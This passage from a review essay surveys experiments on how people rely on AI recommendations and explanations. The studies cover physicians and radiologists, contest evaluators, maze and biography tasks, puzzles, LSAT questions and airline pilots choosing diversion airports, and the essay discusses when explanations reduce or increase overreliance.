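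The errors may also have differed. The first item on the list was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right answer was second. The step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in four cases. If the list's mistakes were more convincing, the radiologists who saw it would seem more likely to accept wrong advice than they really were.

The list gives reasons for each possibility but also ranks them, so the physician can still see which answer the AI ranked first. It is therefore not a fair test of option analysis, but its results suggest that a ranked list is a poor safeguard when the first item is wrong.

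### What could explain the difference between the two medical studies

Chance may account for some of the difference between the physicians' and radiologists' results. Among the primary care physicians, the estimated effect of adding a written explanation was –8.1 points (interval –20.7 to +4.4). Among the radiologists, the estimated effect of step-by-step reasoning was +7.2 points (interval +0.3 to +14.2). A true benefit of three or four points lies within both intervals, but the estimates are far enough apart that differences between the experiments probably also matter.

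**The kind of explanation** is one such difference. In the skin experiments, one AI system classified the image and GPT-4V then generated reasons for that classification. If the classifier mislabeled a mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V generated reasons for melanoma. Such an explanation cannot improve the prediction, and readers can detect an error only if the reasons are visibly weak. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced the reasoning and the diagnosis together, and asking for reasoning improved the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues warn that such reasoning may still not reflect how a model reached its answer.

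The simpler displays also differed. In the skin experiment, the primary care physicians saw a prediction with a confidence percentage, which quickly indicated when to be careful. The radiologists who saw "the answer alone" read a short piece of prose without a percentage. Explanations may have looked less useful in the skin experiment partly because the simpler display was better.

The type of case affects how much of an explanation a physician can check. Radiologists could compare each step of the reasoning with the patient's age, symptoms and scans. The primary care physicians had one photograph and no history, so a written explanation could do little more than describe what they could already see. Explanations should help more when they are easy to check.

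The two groups also differed greatly in how often they could solve the cases without help. The primary care physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, while the unaided radiologists got more than three-quarters of the cases right in the restricted analysis. One more piece of reasoning may be all a person needs if they can nearly solve a case, but they may find it difficult to use if they don't recognise the disease at all.

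The AI's error rate is a less likely reason why explanations seemed to help one group and not the other, because it was similar for both. The AI was right about 79% of the time for the primary care physicians and between 75% and 80% of the time for the two radiology groups that saw a single diagnosis.

The error rate may matter more outside this range. In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues describe, primary care physicians diagnosed skin disease with two AI systems. The gap in their accuracy between patients with light and dark skin narrowed with an AI that was right 84% of the time and widened with one that was right 47% of the time. Xu and colleagues infer that physicians may accept wrong predictions from a weaker AI, especially on cases they find difficult. If so, the apparent resilience in their own experiment may not extend to less accurate systems.

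### Screening entries to a health contest

In both medical studies, each case had a correct diagnosis, but many organisations use AI for judgments on which experts disagree, such as which projects to fund. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in a real contest run by MIT Solve, a platform that supports social ventures.

The 228 evaluators, 72 classed as experts and 156 as community screeners, screened 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each entry was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were objective questions of fact, and others were subjective and depended on the evaluator's opinion.

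The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions. In one, the evaluator had no AI help. In another, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the entry and named the criteria for failure. In the third, it also gave a written rationale. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, or about 13 per evaluator.

#### How often evaluators agreed with the AI

Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Seeing the AI's rationale made no significant difference when it recommended a pass or a failure on objective criteria. But when it recommended a failure on subjective criteria, evaluators who saw the rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation.

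According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, evaluators overall agreed with the AI about 75% of the time, whether or not they saw its reasons. Evaluators without AI help gave the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that AI help made evaluators 19% more likely to agree with the AI. That fits Okoone's figures only if it means 19 percentage points.

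Reliance on the AI therefore explains only part of the 75%. The rationale affected decisions mainly when the AI recommended rejection, an effect that is not visible in the similar averages for the two AI conditions.

#### Whether they made better decisions

To measure quality, the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts. A false positive was an entry the evaluators passed but the experts would have rejected, and a false negative was one the evaluators rejected but the experts would have advanced. This is a sensible benchmark for a contest, since the first round is meant to find entries that more careful judges will want to see. But an entry the experts would reject may still be a good idea, and the benchmark doesn't measure which projects would have succeeded.

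Two versions of the study describe its results differently. In the conference version, Lane and colleagues report that both forms of AI help led to better decisions than no help, and that adding the rationale brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the verdict alone improved decisions. In both versions, adding the rationale increased compliance but didn't lead to better decisions than the verdict alone. The versions differ on whether a verdict with a rationale is better than no AI help, so it would be unwise to rely on either answer.

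The newer version also reports that rationales substantially increased false negatives. Evaluators who read a persuasive case against an entry were more likely to reject it, even when the experts would have accepted it. The conference version suggests that rationales may cause evaluators to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

The researchers call it a *productive override* when an evaluator correctly rejects the AI's recommendation. The rate of productive overrides is similar in concept to the recovery rate, except that the experts' opinion determines what counts as correct. According to the passage Wright quotes, rationales "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification." Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the rate of productive overrides in each condition, so their accounts support the direction of the effect but not its size.

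The mouse-tracking data in Lane and colleagues' original working paper complicate the claim that people stop checking. Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective failure were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had a rationale to read. Some evaluators seem to have used the rationale to find fault with the recommendation, though those who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view. An override is not necessarily correct, so the finding is compatible with a fall in productive overrides.

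The difference between objective and subjective criteria fits the pattern in the medical studies. An evaluator can check the application for a missing fact, but has nothing comparable to check when the AI's objection is that an idea is not original enough. GPT-4 can write a fluent argument in either case. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the organisation is considering automatically rejecting the weakest applications while continuing to guard against false negatives, but it does not yet feel ready to use AI-written rationales in its feedback to applicants.

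### Does expertise protect people from bad explanations?

Xu and colleagues propose that experts and lay people use explanations for different purposes. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and can check the explanation against it, while a lay person may form an opinion from the explanation itself. This is a plausible explanation for why lay people did so badly with wrong explanations, but comparing the two groups cannot test it because they had different tasks.

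A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the share classed as deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher (p = .037). This supports the idea that experience helps people resist errors. If the students were also less able to solve the cases by themselves, the deference measure probably exaggerates the difference, but this objection does not apply to their greater reliance on correct predictions.

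Specialists may also gain more from good explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013). Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In an earlier experiment with a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations also increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses.

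Together with the radiology results, this suggests that benefiting from an explanation depends on knowledge of the particular kind of case rather than on general medical training. Dermatologists looking at possible melanomas and radiologists looking at scans can compare an explanation with what they know. Primary care physicians know far more medicine than lay people, but they recognised the skin conditions so rarely that they may not have known enough to benefit from the explanations. No experiment has tested this by giving the same cases and explanations to generalists and specialists.

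Within radiology, specialisation made less difference. Spitzer and colleagues compared the formats among general radiologists and among specialists working on cases from their own field. Accuracy was highest with step-by-step reasoning in both groups. Among the specialists, it raised accuracy by 13.0 points over no AI, compared with 7.9 points for the answer alone and 3.7 for the list. The pattern was broadly similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience.

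The contest gives less reason to count on expertise, because AI recommendations and rationales affected experts and community screeners similarly. Lane and colleagues defined experts by their connection to MIT Solve, as employees, financial sponsors or reviewers, which is a rough guide to how much someone knows about health projects. But knowledge may also offer less protection against bad advice when the judgment is subjective. An expert can reject an argument based on a dose they know is wrong, but can answer a claim that a project lacks originality only with a competing opinion.

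## Puzzles and reasoning tests: what happens as the task gets harder

In medicine, explanations seemed to help most when physicians knew enough to check them, but those experiments compared different people on different cases. Puzzles and short reading tasks allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can make the same task harder for similar participants. Two such experiments seem to contradict each other. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI when mazes were hard but made no clear difference when they were easy. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) had people guess professions from short biographies, and found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

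### Mazes with a highlighted path

In the maze experiment, participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. The easy mazes were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Half the participants saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

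Of the 340 participants, half solved easy and medium mazes and half solved hard ones. After some practice with feedback, the easy and medium group did 30 test mazes, six of them with a wrong recommendation. The hard group did 15 test mazes.

When people saw only a recommendation, they followed wrong ones far more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. The table shows how much the highlighted route helped. Its figures are converted from Vasconcelos and colleagues' model estimates, which appear to be in log-odds, since some are too large to be differences between percentages.

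| Maze | Reduction in the odds of following a wrong recommendation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.2 times | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | 2.5 times | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | 5.7 times | 2.4 to 15.8 |

If half the people given only a recommendation followed it when it was wrong, a 5.7-fold reduction in the odds would lower that share to about 15%. The benefit on hard mazes recurred in a later experiment with 114 new participants, and in an exploratory analysis the route also improved people's accuracy on these mazes.

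The result for easy mazes is much less certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues count it as support for their prediction that explanations make no difference on easy mazes, but the interval runs from a fivefold increase in the odds to a nearly ninefold reduction. They kept only easy mazes that all six test solvers got right, so there was probably little overreliance to reduce. The experiment shows that the route helps on hard mazes, but not that it helps more there than on easy ones.

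### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by it, although they may not do this consciously. A simple inequality captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

(*q* – *p*) × *R* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of being right after accepting the AI's answer unchecked, *q* is the chance of being right after checking, *R* is the reward for a right answer, and *c* is the verification cost in the same units as the reward.

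When a large maze has no highlighted route, a person has to solve the maze to check the recommendation, so the effort of checking, *c*, is high. Highlighting the route lowers *c* sharply, because the person only has to look for a place where the line crosses a wall. On a small maze, *c* is low with or without highlighting.

The researchers tested this account by varying how hard the AI's answer was to check while keeping the answer the same. In one experiment, another 170 participants saw the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted line, but people had to trace each step themselves. On both medium and hard mazes, the odds of following a wrong recommendation were about five times higher with the written directions than with the highlighted route. The written directions did no better than a recommendation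 alone. This is the best evidence for the account because only the effort of using the explanation changed.

Another version made errors almost impossible to miss by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong recommendation. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people do not stick with an AI's answer once they know it is wrong.

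The size of the reward also affected overreliance. In the experiment with 114 people, each participant earned one cent per correct hard maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. If accepting a recommendation gives an 80% chance of being right and checking gives certainty, checking is worth a fifth of a cent with the smaller bonus and 10 cents with the larger one. The larger bonus cut the odds of following a wrong recommendation by a factor of about 2.5. But in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, overreliance persisted even when raters could double their pay. This may be because checking a claim online takes longer than tracing a path through a maze and may not show whether the claim is true.

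In one experiment, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only a recommendation for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower offer over five choices to estimate how much pay they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People therefore seem to recognise which explanations save them effort.

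The account groups solving the task alone with checking the AI's answer. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) separates them in a simulation whose agents can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. In this model, the effort of verifying includes correcting a wrong answer. That is a useful addition, because someone who finds an error often still has to find the right answer. For example, someone who sees the AI's route cross a wall has ruled out one exit and still has three to choose from.

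### Biographies with highlighted words

Zhang and colleagues wanted to study difficulty that comes from ambiguity rather than extra work. A large maze takes more work than a small one but still has one clear solution. In many real decisions, such as reading a medical image, a hard case may take no more work than an easy one but have more than one plausible answer.

The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. After some practice without help, they judged 19 biographies, each with an AI recommendation. Fourteen of the recommendations were right and five were wrong. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for or against the AI's answer. The AI was a simple statistical model that classified biographies by the words they contained.

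The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no help. If *a* is the share of unaided people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

*d* = 1 – (*a* – 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the same profession, the score is 0.5. A biography counts as easy if nearly everyone gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

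One of the easiest biographies described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had begun her teaching career at an elementary school. The AI labelled her a professor. The hardest described a movement therapist who had founded a centre for children with learning difficulties. The AI's answer was "psychologist", but the dataset's was "teacher".

The percentages below follow from the coefficients of Zhang and colleagues' statistical models and cover only biographies that the AI got wrong.

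| | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: chose the AI's wrong answer | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium: chose the AI's wrong answer | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard: chose the AI's wrong answer | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| Easy: correct | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Medium: correct | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Hard: correct | 34% | 18% | 20% |

People did worse with a recommendation than without one at every level of difficulty, whether or not it came with highlights. The highlights appear to have reversed about half of that decline on easy biographies and almost none of it on hard ones.

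The evidence for that pattern is fairly weak. The effect of highlights on agreement with the AI's errors changed significantly across the range of difficulty (p = .039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = .118). The two groups with AI help did not differ significantly within any difficulty level, even on easy biographies (p = .141 for agreement). The study also used only three easy biographies and three hard ones, so one unusual text could have had a large influence. The paper's title states the finding more firmly than these results justify.

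### Does the cost of checking resolve the conflict?

The results for easy tasks may not conflict. The estimate for easy mazes is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit, and the benefit on easy biographies could be due to chance.

The results for hard biographies and hard mazes differ. The p-value for the hard biographies implies that highlighted words reduced the odds of following a wrong recommendation by a factor of about 1.5 at most. For hard mazes, the lower end of the interval for the reduction is a factor of 2.4.

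Effort alone cannot explain this difference. A biography is only a few sentences long, so rereading it takes little effort, but rereading a hard one does not settle the answer. A highlight on "therapist" or "learning difficulties" would show why the AI chose "psychologist", but the reader would still not know whether the woman was a psychologist or a teacher. In the inequality, *c* is low both for a hard biography and for a hard maze with a highlighted route, but *q* is hardly higher than *p* for the biography and close to 100% for the maze.

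The account therefore explains the hard cases if it includes how conclusive a check is as well as how much effort it takes. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the AI's reasoning with. They cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations improve reliance only when they let people verify the answer, and an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations of this type improved reliance in a task that participants knew something about, but not in an unfamiliar one.

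Following the AI on a hard biography may be reasonable. Someone torn between two professions has about a 50% chance of guessing right, while the AI was right on 74% of the biographies in the main part of the experiment. Participants did not know that figure, but many may have assumed the AI would guess better than they would. Following the AI still counts as overreliance whenever it is wrong.

The account fits the easy biographies less well. Of the people who saw the AI's wrong recommendation, 21% chose it, compared with 4% of unaided people, although reading a few sentences would have been enough to reject it. The bonus was only one penny per correct answer, so perhaps even this small effort did not seem worthwhile. But people may also have believed that the AI had noticed something they had missed, which would not be a matter of effort.

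It is also unclear why highlights would help on easy biographies, if they do. Both research teams had expected explanations to make no difference on easy tasks, because people can solve them anyway. Zhang and colleagues now suggest that someone who knows the answer can use the highlights to see where the AI went wrong. This is possible, but the effect should be replicated before researchers put much effort into explaining it.

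The experiments also differ in whether the explanations expose mistakes. In the maze explanations, every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Highlighting influential words does not reveal errors in this way, and neither do the written explanations that misled lay people about moles. A direct test would include both kinds of difficulty and both kinds of explanation in the same experiment, for instance by giving the readers of hard biographies a staff directory to check.

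### Checking longer texts

Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia articles with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. They stopped both experiments well short of the planned number of participants because the effects did not look large.

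The researchers think the hard version was too easy because people could skim five paragraphs for key words. In one experiment, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the hard version without highlights said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. This explanation is sensible, but the clear results still come from an artificial task that the researchers adopted after a more realistic one had shown little. Fact-checkers and analysts work with text, so the Wikipedia experiments may be the better guide to how much highlighting would help them.

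Longer answers cause a different problem. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, when participants checked AI answers that were lists or summaries of a document, retrieved passages and written explanations both led to lower accuracy than the full document, although the difference was only numerical. Written explanations also increased reliance on these answers. A passage can confirm that an item belongs on a list without showing that the list is complete. To check that, the reader has to go back to the document, and having a passage or explanation may make this seem unnecessary.

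*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a formal measure of whether a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It reports that making justifications more helpful in this way requires outside information suited to the subject. That fits the comparison between mazes and biographies. People can find errors in the AI's reasoning by checking it against the maze's walls, which are independent of that reasoning, while highlighted words only show them what the AI considered important.

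### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of support on two kinds of hard problem. The study did not compare easy and hard versions of either kind, but its results show how much the value of an explanation depends on the task. The participants were university science and engineering students, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

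The visual puzzles were *RAVEN matrices*, grids of shapes with a missing panel. The solver works out the pattern and chooses the missing panel from eight options. In a preliminary experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer at each stage.

The AI's explanation made people more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

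The students were also more likely to follow the AI when they were less confident in their first answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was at the lowest level and 35.9% of the time if it was at the highest. This is sensible if confidence reflects ability, but it also means that people are most likely to switch to the AI's answer on the puzzles they find hardest.

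#### The puzzle experiment

The main puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20. Each student worked on ten difficult puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group worked alone, and one saw only the AI's answer. The other three groups saw the answer plus one addition, which was a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each of the eight options.

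| | Written explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct AI answers | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Recovery rate | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 57.0% | 60.5% |

The 57.0% follows from the other two figures in its column and the AI's 60% accuracy.

The gap in recovery is based on only 80 decisions in each group, of which 13 were correct with the explanation and 30 with the probabilities. Across all four groups with AI help, the differences in recovery narrowly missed significance (p = .055), and the differences in agreement were not close to it (p = .210). Overall accuracy in these groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences. All four did far better than the students who worked alone, who got 24.6% right.

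The groups also saw different puzzles, because their answers came from two models that made different mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, supplied the answers in the explanation group, and DCNet, a specialised image model, supplied them in the probability group. The four errors in the explanation group may have been harder to spot. The puzzle experiment gives only a weak reason to prefer probabilities to written explanations.

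Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the probability group would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer had stood otherwise. With this confidence-based routing, accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. All of the gain would have come from preventing students from rejecting the AI's correct answers. Agreement with correct answers would have risen to 95.0%, while the recovery rate would have fallen slightly, to 31.2%. The threshold was set before the researchers looked at the students' results, but with only ten puzzles, the outcome depends heavily on which puzzles the researchers chose.

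#### The law-school questions

The other experiment used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question gives a short argument and asks, for example, which of four options weakens it. Eighty students in four groups of 20 answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the written explanations and the probabilities. The expert explanations came from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had based them on a commercial study guide.

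| | Agreement with correct AI answers | Recovery rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

AI-written explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than every other form of help (p < .001). Students who received them also had the highest agreement with correct answers and the highest recovery rate, whereas most of the explanations in earlier experiments improved one at the expense of the other. Students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The test of the recovery rates is doubtful, because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy.

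These explanations may have worked partly because they covered more than the AI's own choice. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to say in one or two sentences how each of the four options related to the argument. If students saw all of these comments, they received a recommendation and something close to option analysis.

The probabilities helped little because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. DCNet spread its probabilities more widely over the puzzle options. Showing an AI's uncertainty can warn people only about errors it made with low confidence.

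The group with AI-written explanations beat the AI's 60%, but this does not establish complementarity, because no group worked without help and the students might have done well alone. The 60% also understates ChatGPT-5's normal accuracy on such questions, since the researchers had selected questions it got wrong. In ordinary use, with far fewer errors to catch, students might well have done worse than the AI. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which also used LSAT questions, found no benefit from explanations over the AI's answer alone.

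#### Why explanations helped on only one of the tasks

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of an explanation should match the form of the problem. An LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so a student can compare them line by line. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a person first has to turn it back into shapes and positions. The written directions in the maze experiment had the same drawback and did not help either.

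The effort of checking the AI's advice could explain this, but the two tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these factors. The maze experiment is better evidence on this point because it presented the same route in two forms.

### When the AI fails at something easy

People also have to decide whether to use an AI, often after seeing it make mistakes. Language models can fail at tasks people find simple and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". A person who sees a model fail at something simple might reasonably conclude that it is unreliable at everything.

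Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten project-planning diagrams. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar branch. The tool made one, three or five errors, which were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

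Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. The software drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much could use the tool at that price. People do best under this procedure by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bid measures reliance.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, and both decreases were significant. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams mattered much less. People bid 23 cents on average after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which is not a significant difference (p = .161). However, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them (p = .036).

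The number of errors also had less effect on bids than on expected winnings. Someone who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would bid 45 cents after seeing one error in ten and 25 cents after seeing five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents, mainly because people bid so little after seeing only one error. They had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do this well.

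In an exploratory analysis, one group did respond to easy errors. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues think that people who know less about AI have weaker expectations of it, so an odd pattern of errors influences them more.

The main comparison uses average bids, so it cannot show whether participants learned where the tool was reliable. Someone who had seen it fail on every simple diagram and succeed on every complex one should bid very little for the simple diagrams and a lot for the complex ones, but their average bid could be the same as that of someone who had noticed no pattern. Analysing the bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would distinguish the two. This matters for decision support because users who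 know which answers to doubt can skip checking the rest.

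## Support before the decision: pilots, investors and chess players

In most of the experiments so far, people received the AI's help when they had the whole case in front of them and only had to answer. Support can also come earlier, while someone is still collecting facts or working out a plan. Researchers have compared this earlier support with recommendations in studies of airline pilots, investors and chess players.

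The comparison depends on whether people reason backward or forward. In *backward reasoning*, they start from a proposed answer and look for grounds to accept or reject it, as when a reviewer sees "False" beside the claim about the bridge and then looks for figures that fit. In *forward reasoning*, they start from the evidence and work towards an answer, as when a reviewer reads the minutes and the auditor's report before reaching a verdict.

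The main worry about backward reasoning is that people consider only information relevant to the proposed answer, and so miss anything the system left out. It is not always a bad way to think, since the most successful trainee anaesthetists in Rudolph's study also reasoned backward, though from a conclusion of their own.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

When a flight cannot reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport to divert to. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested ways of supporting this decision on 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Nearly all were first officers. The group had a median of 2,500 flight hours, but half had diverted at most once. They flew a realistic Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside it.

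Every version of the tablet software showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runways, the weather, the flying time and the fuel the aircraft would have left. The versions differed in when pilots could see this display and what the software added to it. Eight pilots used each version.

| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No display | Map and table |
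| Recommendations | No display | Map and table, highlighted problems, up to three recommended airports |
| Continuous support | Map and table, highlighted problems | The same, with highlights adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | As for continuous support | As for recommendations |

The highlights marked possible problems in yellow or red. A 16-knot crosswind might not be highlighted in normal flight but would be after an engine failure. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned formula that scored each airport against a list of criteria that pilots could edit.

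The "both" version worked like the recommendation version once an emergency began, so comparing the two isolates the effect of having the display beforehand. A comparison of recommendations alone with continuous support alone is harder to interpret, because those versions differ in timing as well as in whether they name an airport.

#### Three emergencies

In the first scenario, an engine failed as the aircraft climbed out of Geneva on its way to London. The software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it.

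In the second scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four pilots had told the researchers beforehand that they would rather fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected participants to resist the recommendation. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI, mostly because it was about ten minutes closer. With so little disagreement, these two scenarios provide almost no evidence about overreliance.

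The third scenario tested whether pilots would think about traffic, which the software did not take into account. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the aircraft was due to land. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg, but many other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered nothing outside the table, and any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was filling up.

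| Hamburg closure, out of 8 pilots | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided Hanover for other reasons only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pilots given recommendations were significantly more likely to choose Hanover than pilots without AI (p = .02, one-sided). Pilots given continuous support, alone or with recommendations, also chose Hanover more often than pilots without AI, but these increases were not significant.

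These counts don't show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of .61 for six pilots against four, and .31 for six against three. The harm from recommendations is also less certain if we count only the pilots who thought of the traffic, because two of the unaided pilots avoided the trap by happening to prefer Berlin. The count is then five pilots without AI against two with recommendations, a difference that is not significant even on a one-sided test (p = .16).

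#### Did pilots reason forward?

The researchers coded what the pilots said as they thought aloud. After the engine failure, all eight pilots who had only recommendations began with the airports the software listed. Six of the eight with continuous support came up with options of their own. In the medical emergency, many pilots with both kinds of help had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and used the recommendation to confirm their plan. Those who had only recommendations tended to start from the recommended airport and look for reasons against it.

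In the Hamburg scenario, three pilots in the recommendation group set the AI's suggestions aside and thought the problem through themselves. Two of them considered the traffic, which no one else in the group did. This fits the idea that forward reasoning helps people notice what a system leaves out, though pilots who set recommendations aside may simply be more thorough.

Preparation is a doubtful explanation for the lower count in the group with both kinds of help. Pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. When Hamburg closed, they needed a convenient airport near the destination, and Zhang and colleagues say the preparation did not apply. The researchers also could not tell from the recordings whether recommendations affected the prepared pilots' thinking any differently.

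Half the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although they never saw a recommendation. The software's highlights may have steered them. It marked slightly wet runways in red at Berlin and some other airports. Pilots without AI saw the same runway reports and dismissed them with little or no comment. Many of those who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, even when they considered the runway safe. Software that grades the evidence makes part of the judgement for the user, much as the diagnosis did in the life-support experiment.

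Software can also direct people's attention while revealing less of its assessment. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues that takes pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without showing how the model classified them. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, which also causes more false alarms. A pathologist who finds no tumour in the suggested regions can therefore be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear.

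#### Decision time

Continuous support did not measurably slow pilots down, although the researchers had expected it to do so while reducing overreliance. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with any of the AI versions than without AI, by 85 seconds with recommendations (p = .066), 99 seconds with continuous support (p = .025) and 119 seconds with both (p = .006). The three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another.

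In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. This difference is the main evidence for the paper's claim that the combination speeds up decisions. Its p-value is .073, which Zhang and colleagues count as significant because they use a threshold of .1 instead of the usual, stricter .05. When Hamburg closed, nothing was urgent and the groups took similar amounts of time.

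A recommendation saved no time over continuous support, which makes sense because pilots who had not prepared still had to spend time checking the recommended airport. But timing began only when a pilot opened the display or switched it to emergency mode, so it excluded any time spent studying the table during normal flight. Continuous support may therefore have moved the work to a quieter part of the flight without reducing it. That is probably useful for an airline, but it would be much less useful in a job with no quiet period, such as working through a queue of claims.

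The pilots valued the gathered data more than the AI features. Thirty of the 32 said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen liked or asked for recommendations, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the display took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Far fewer asked how the AI had arrived at its suggestions.

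### Investors who write down their reasoning first

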